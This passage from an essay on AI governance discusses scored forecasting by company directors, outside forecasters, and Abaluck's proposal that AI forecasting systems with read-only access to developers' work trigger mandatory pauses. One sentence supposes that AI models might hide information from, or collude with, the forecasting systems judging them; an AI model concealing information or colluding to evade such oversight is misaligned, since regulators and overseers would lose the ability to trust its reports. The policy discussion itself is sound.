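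"Marginal-risk" clauses address cases where a developer considers building a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told developers in July to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Directors could also forecast whether their company will invoke its clause within a year. If they gave a high probability, the board would know that its members expect to give in to competition.

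### Candidates, sitting directors and outside forecasters

Most candidates don't have the evidence needed to score them before appointment. A company could give its finalists 40 questions that resolve within two months, but even if the questions were independent, they would only distinguish candidates whose errors differ by at least about 32 points. A supervised version of the short proficiency test would better identify people who handle probabilities badly. One forecaster very roughly guesses that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could become superforecasters by putting in the work. If that is right, requiring candidates to have the title would mainly select people with spare time.

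A continuing duty to forecast avoids this problem and produces forecasts about the company's own decisions. It needs an independent question writer and, above all, directors who will say what they think. If directors' pay or reappointment depended on their scores, they would have more reason to game the scheme, and the company would have to spend more on policing it.

If directors received their scores only as private feedback, they would have little reason to cheat or to understate risks. But they might make little effort, and nobody would notice. The evidence on whether they would learn much is mixed. A short course improved the forecasts of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, but years of surprises did little to improve those of chief financial officers.

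A company could also choose directors on other grounds and buy its forecasts from outsiders. The forecasters would need to see confidential documents, and the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that decision-makers particularly want AI forecasting systems that can use such material. The chief executive also finds that decision-makers often get more use from forecasts of how much a safeguard would reduce a risk than from forecasts of the risk alone. Directors might ignore the outsiders' forecasts or, if no one on the board can question them, accept them uncritically.

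Regulators have the same choice. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter want the AI Office to set up a unit to anticipate AI developments. They would staff it with people who have "a strong track record of technical work on frontier AI" and don't mention a record of accurate predictions.

A company could reasonably combine outside forecasts with sealed forecasts from its directors, and ask for the reasons behind any large gap before a vote.

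### Forecasts that trigger regulation

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that leading AI developers be required to pause when the forecast risk of disaster rises above a set level. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate the chance of particular disasters within one, three, six and 12 months if the developer carried on as planned. During a pause, people would audit the developer's work. The developer could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

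The requirement would let regulators act before a model had shown a dangerous ability. The access also deals with a weakness of outside forecasters, who usually know less than the company. To protect trade secrets, the systems would run in sealed environments and send out only probabilities and explanations, and only regulators could read the explanations.

A board could use Abaluck's template, which specifies each question in five parts: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places covered, and the role the model must have played. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. The model's role could be very hard to establish, since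 investigators would have to work out what the attackers could have done without it.

Nobody could tell from such a question whether the forecasts were any good, so Abaluck wants to test the systems first on more frequent events, such as the release dates of new models, security incidents short of disaster, and how well a model can persuade people to do something mildly costly, like exercising that day. The systems would have to perform well against human forecasters before regulators relied on them. Even then, success at predicting release dates would be weak evidence that a system could estimate the chance of a million deaths.

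Abaluck leaves the trigger level mostly open, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. Random errors would matter a good deal near any such threshold. Suppose the true risk stays at 5% and the monthly estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of three points. If the errors are independent from month to month, there is about a 44% chance that at least one estimate in a year will exceed 10% and stop the developer's work. Requiring two such estimates in a row would cut this chance to about 2%, but delay the response to a real danger by a month.

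Developers might also hide information from the systems, so Abaluck proposes penalties ranging from fines to criminal charges. AI models might do the same, or collude with the systems judging them. Abaluck suggests using several systems from different sources and not telling developers which ones, but doesn't expect to prevent all concealment. Abaluck also concedes that a forecast of high risk shows only that something should be done. To choose a response, regulators would need to know how much each option would reduce the risk.

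### Forecasting inside institutions

Institutions that have tried scored forecasting have often struggled to keep it going. The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. The British government started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for its officials, in 2020. Google launched an internal prediction market in 2005, let it lapse, and started another in 2020. These schemes mostly relied on volunteers, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if senior people were required to take part.

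Sarma and colleagues think leaders underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how a decision would change it. They recommend asking what would happen under each option. They think senior leaders will usually have to insist on this, since planning based on forecasts rarely develops by itself. To increase participation, Abaluck proposes giving employees money that they must use to trade in an internal market.

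A board could apply both ideas to its own meetings. Each director would have to submit a probability of a serious incident under each option before management could put a release to a vote. The minutes would record the spread of those forecasts and the board's reasons for its choice, so that a later board could check them against what happened.
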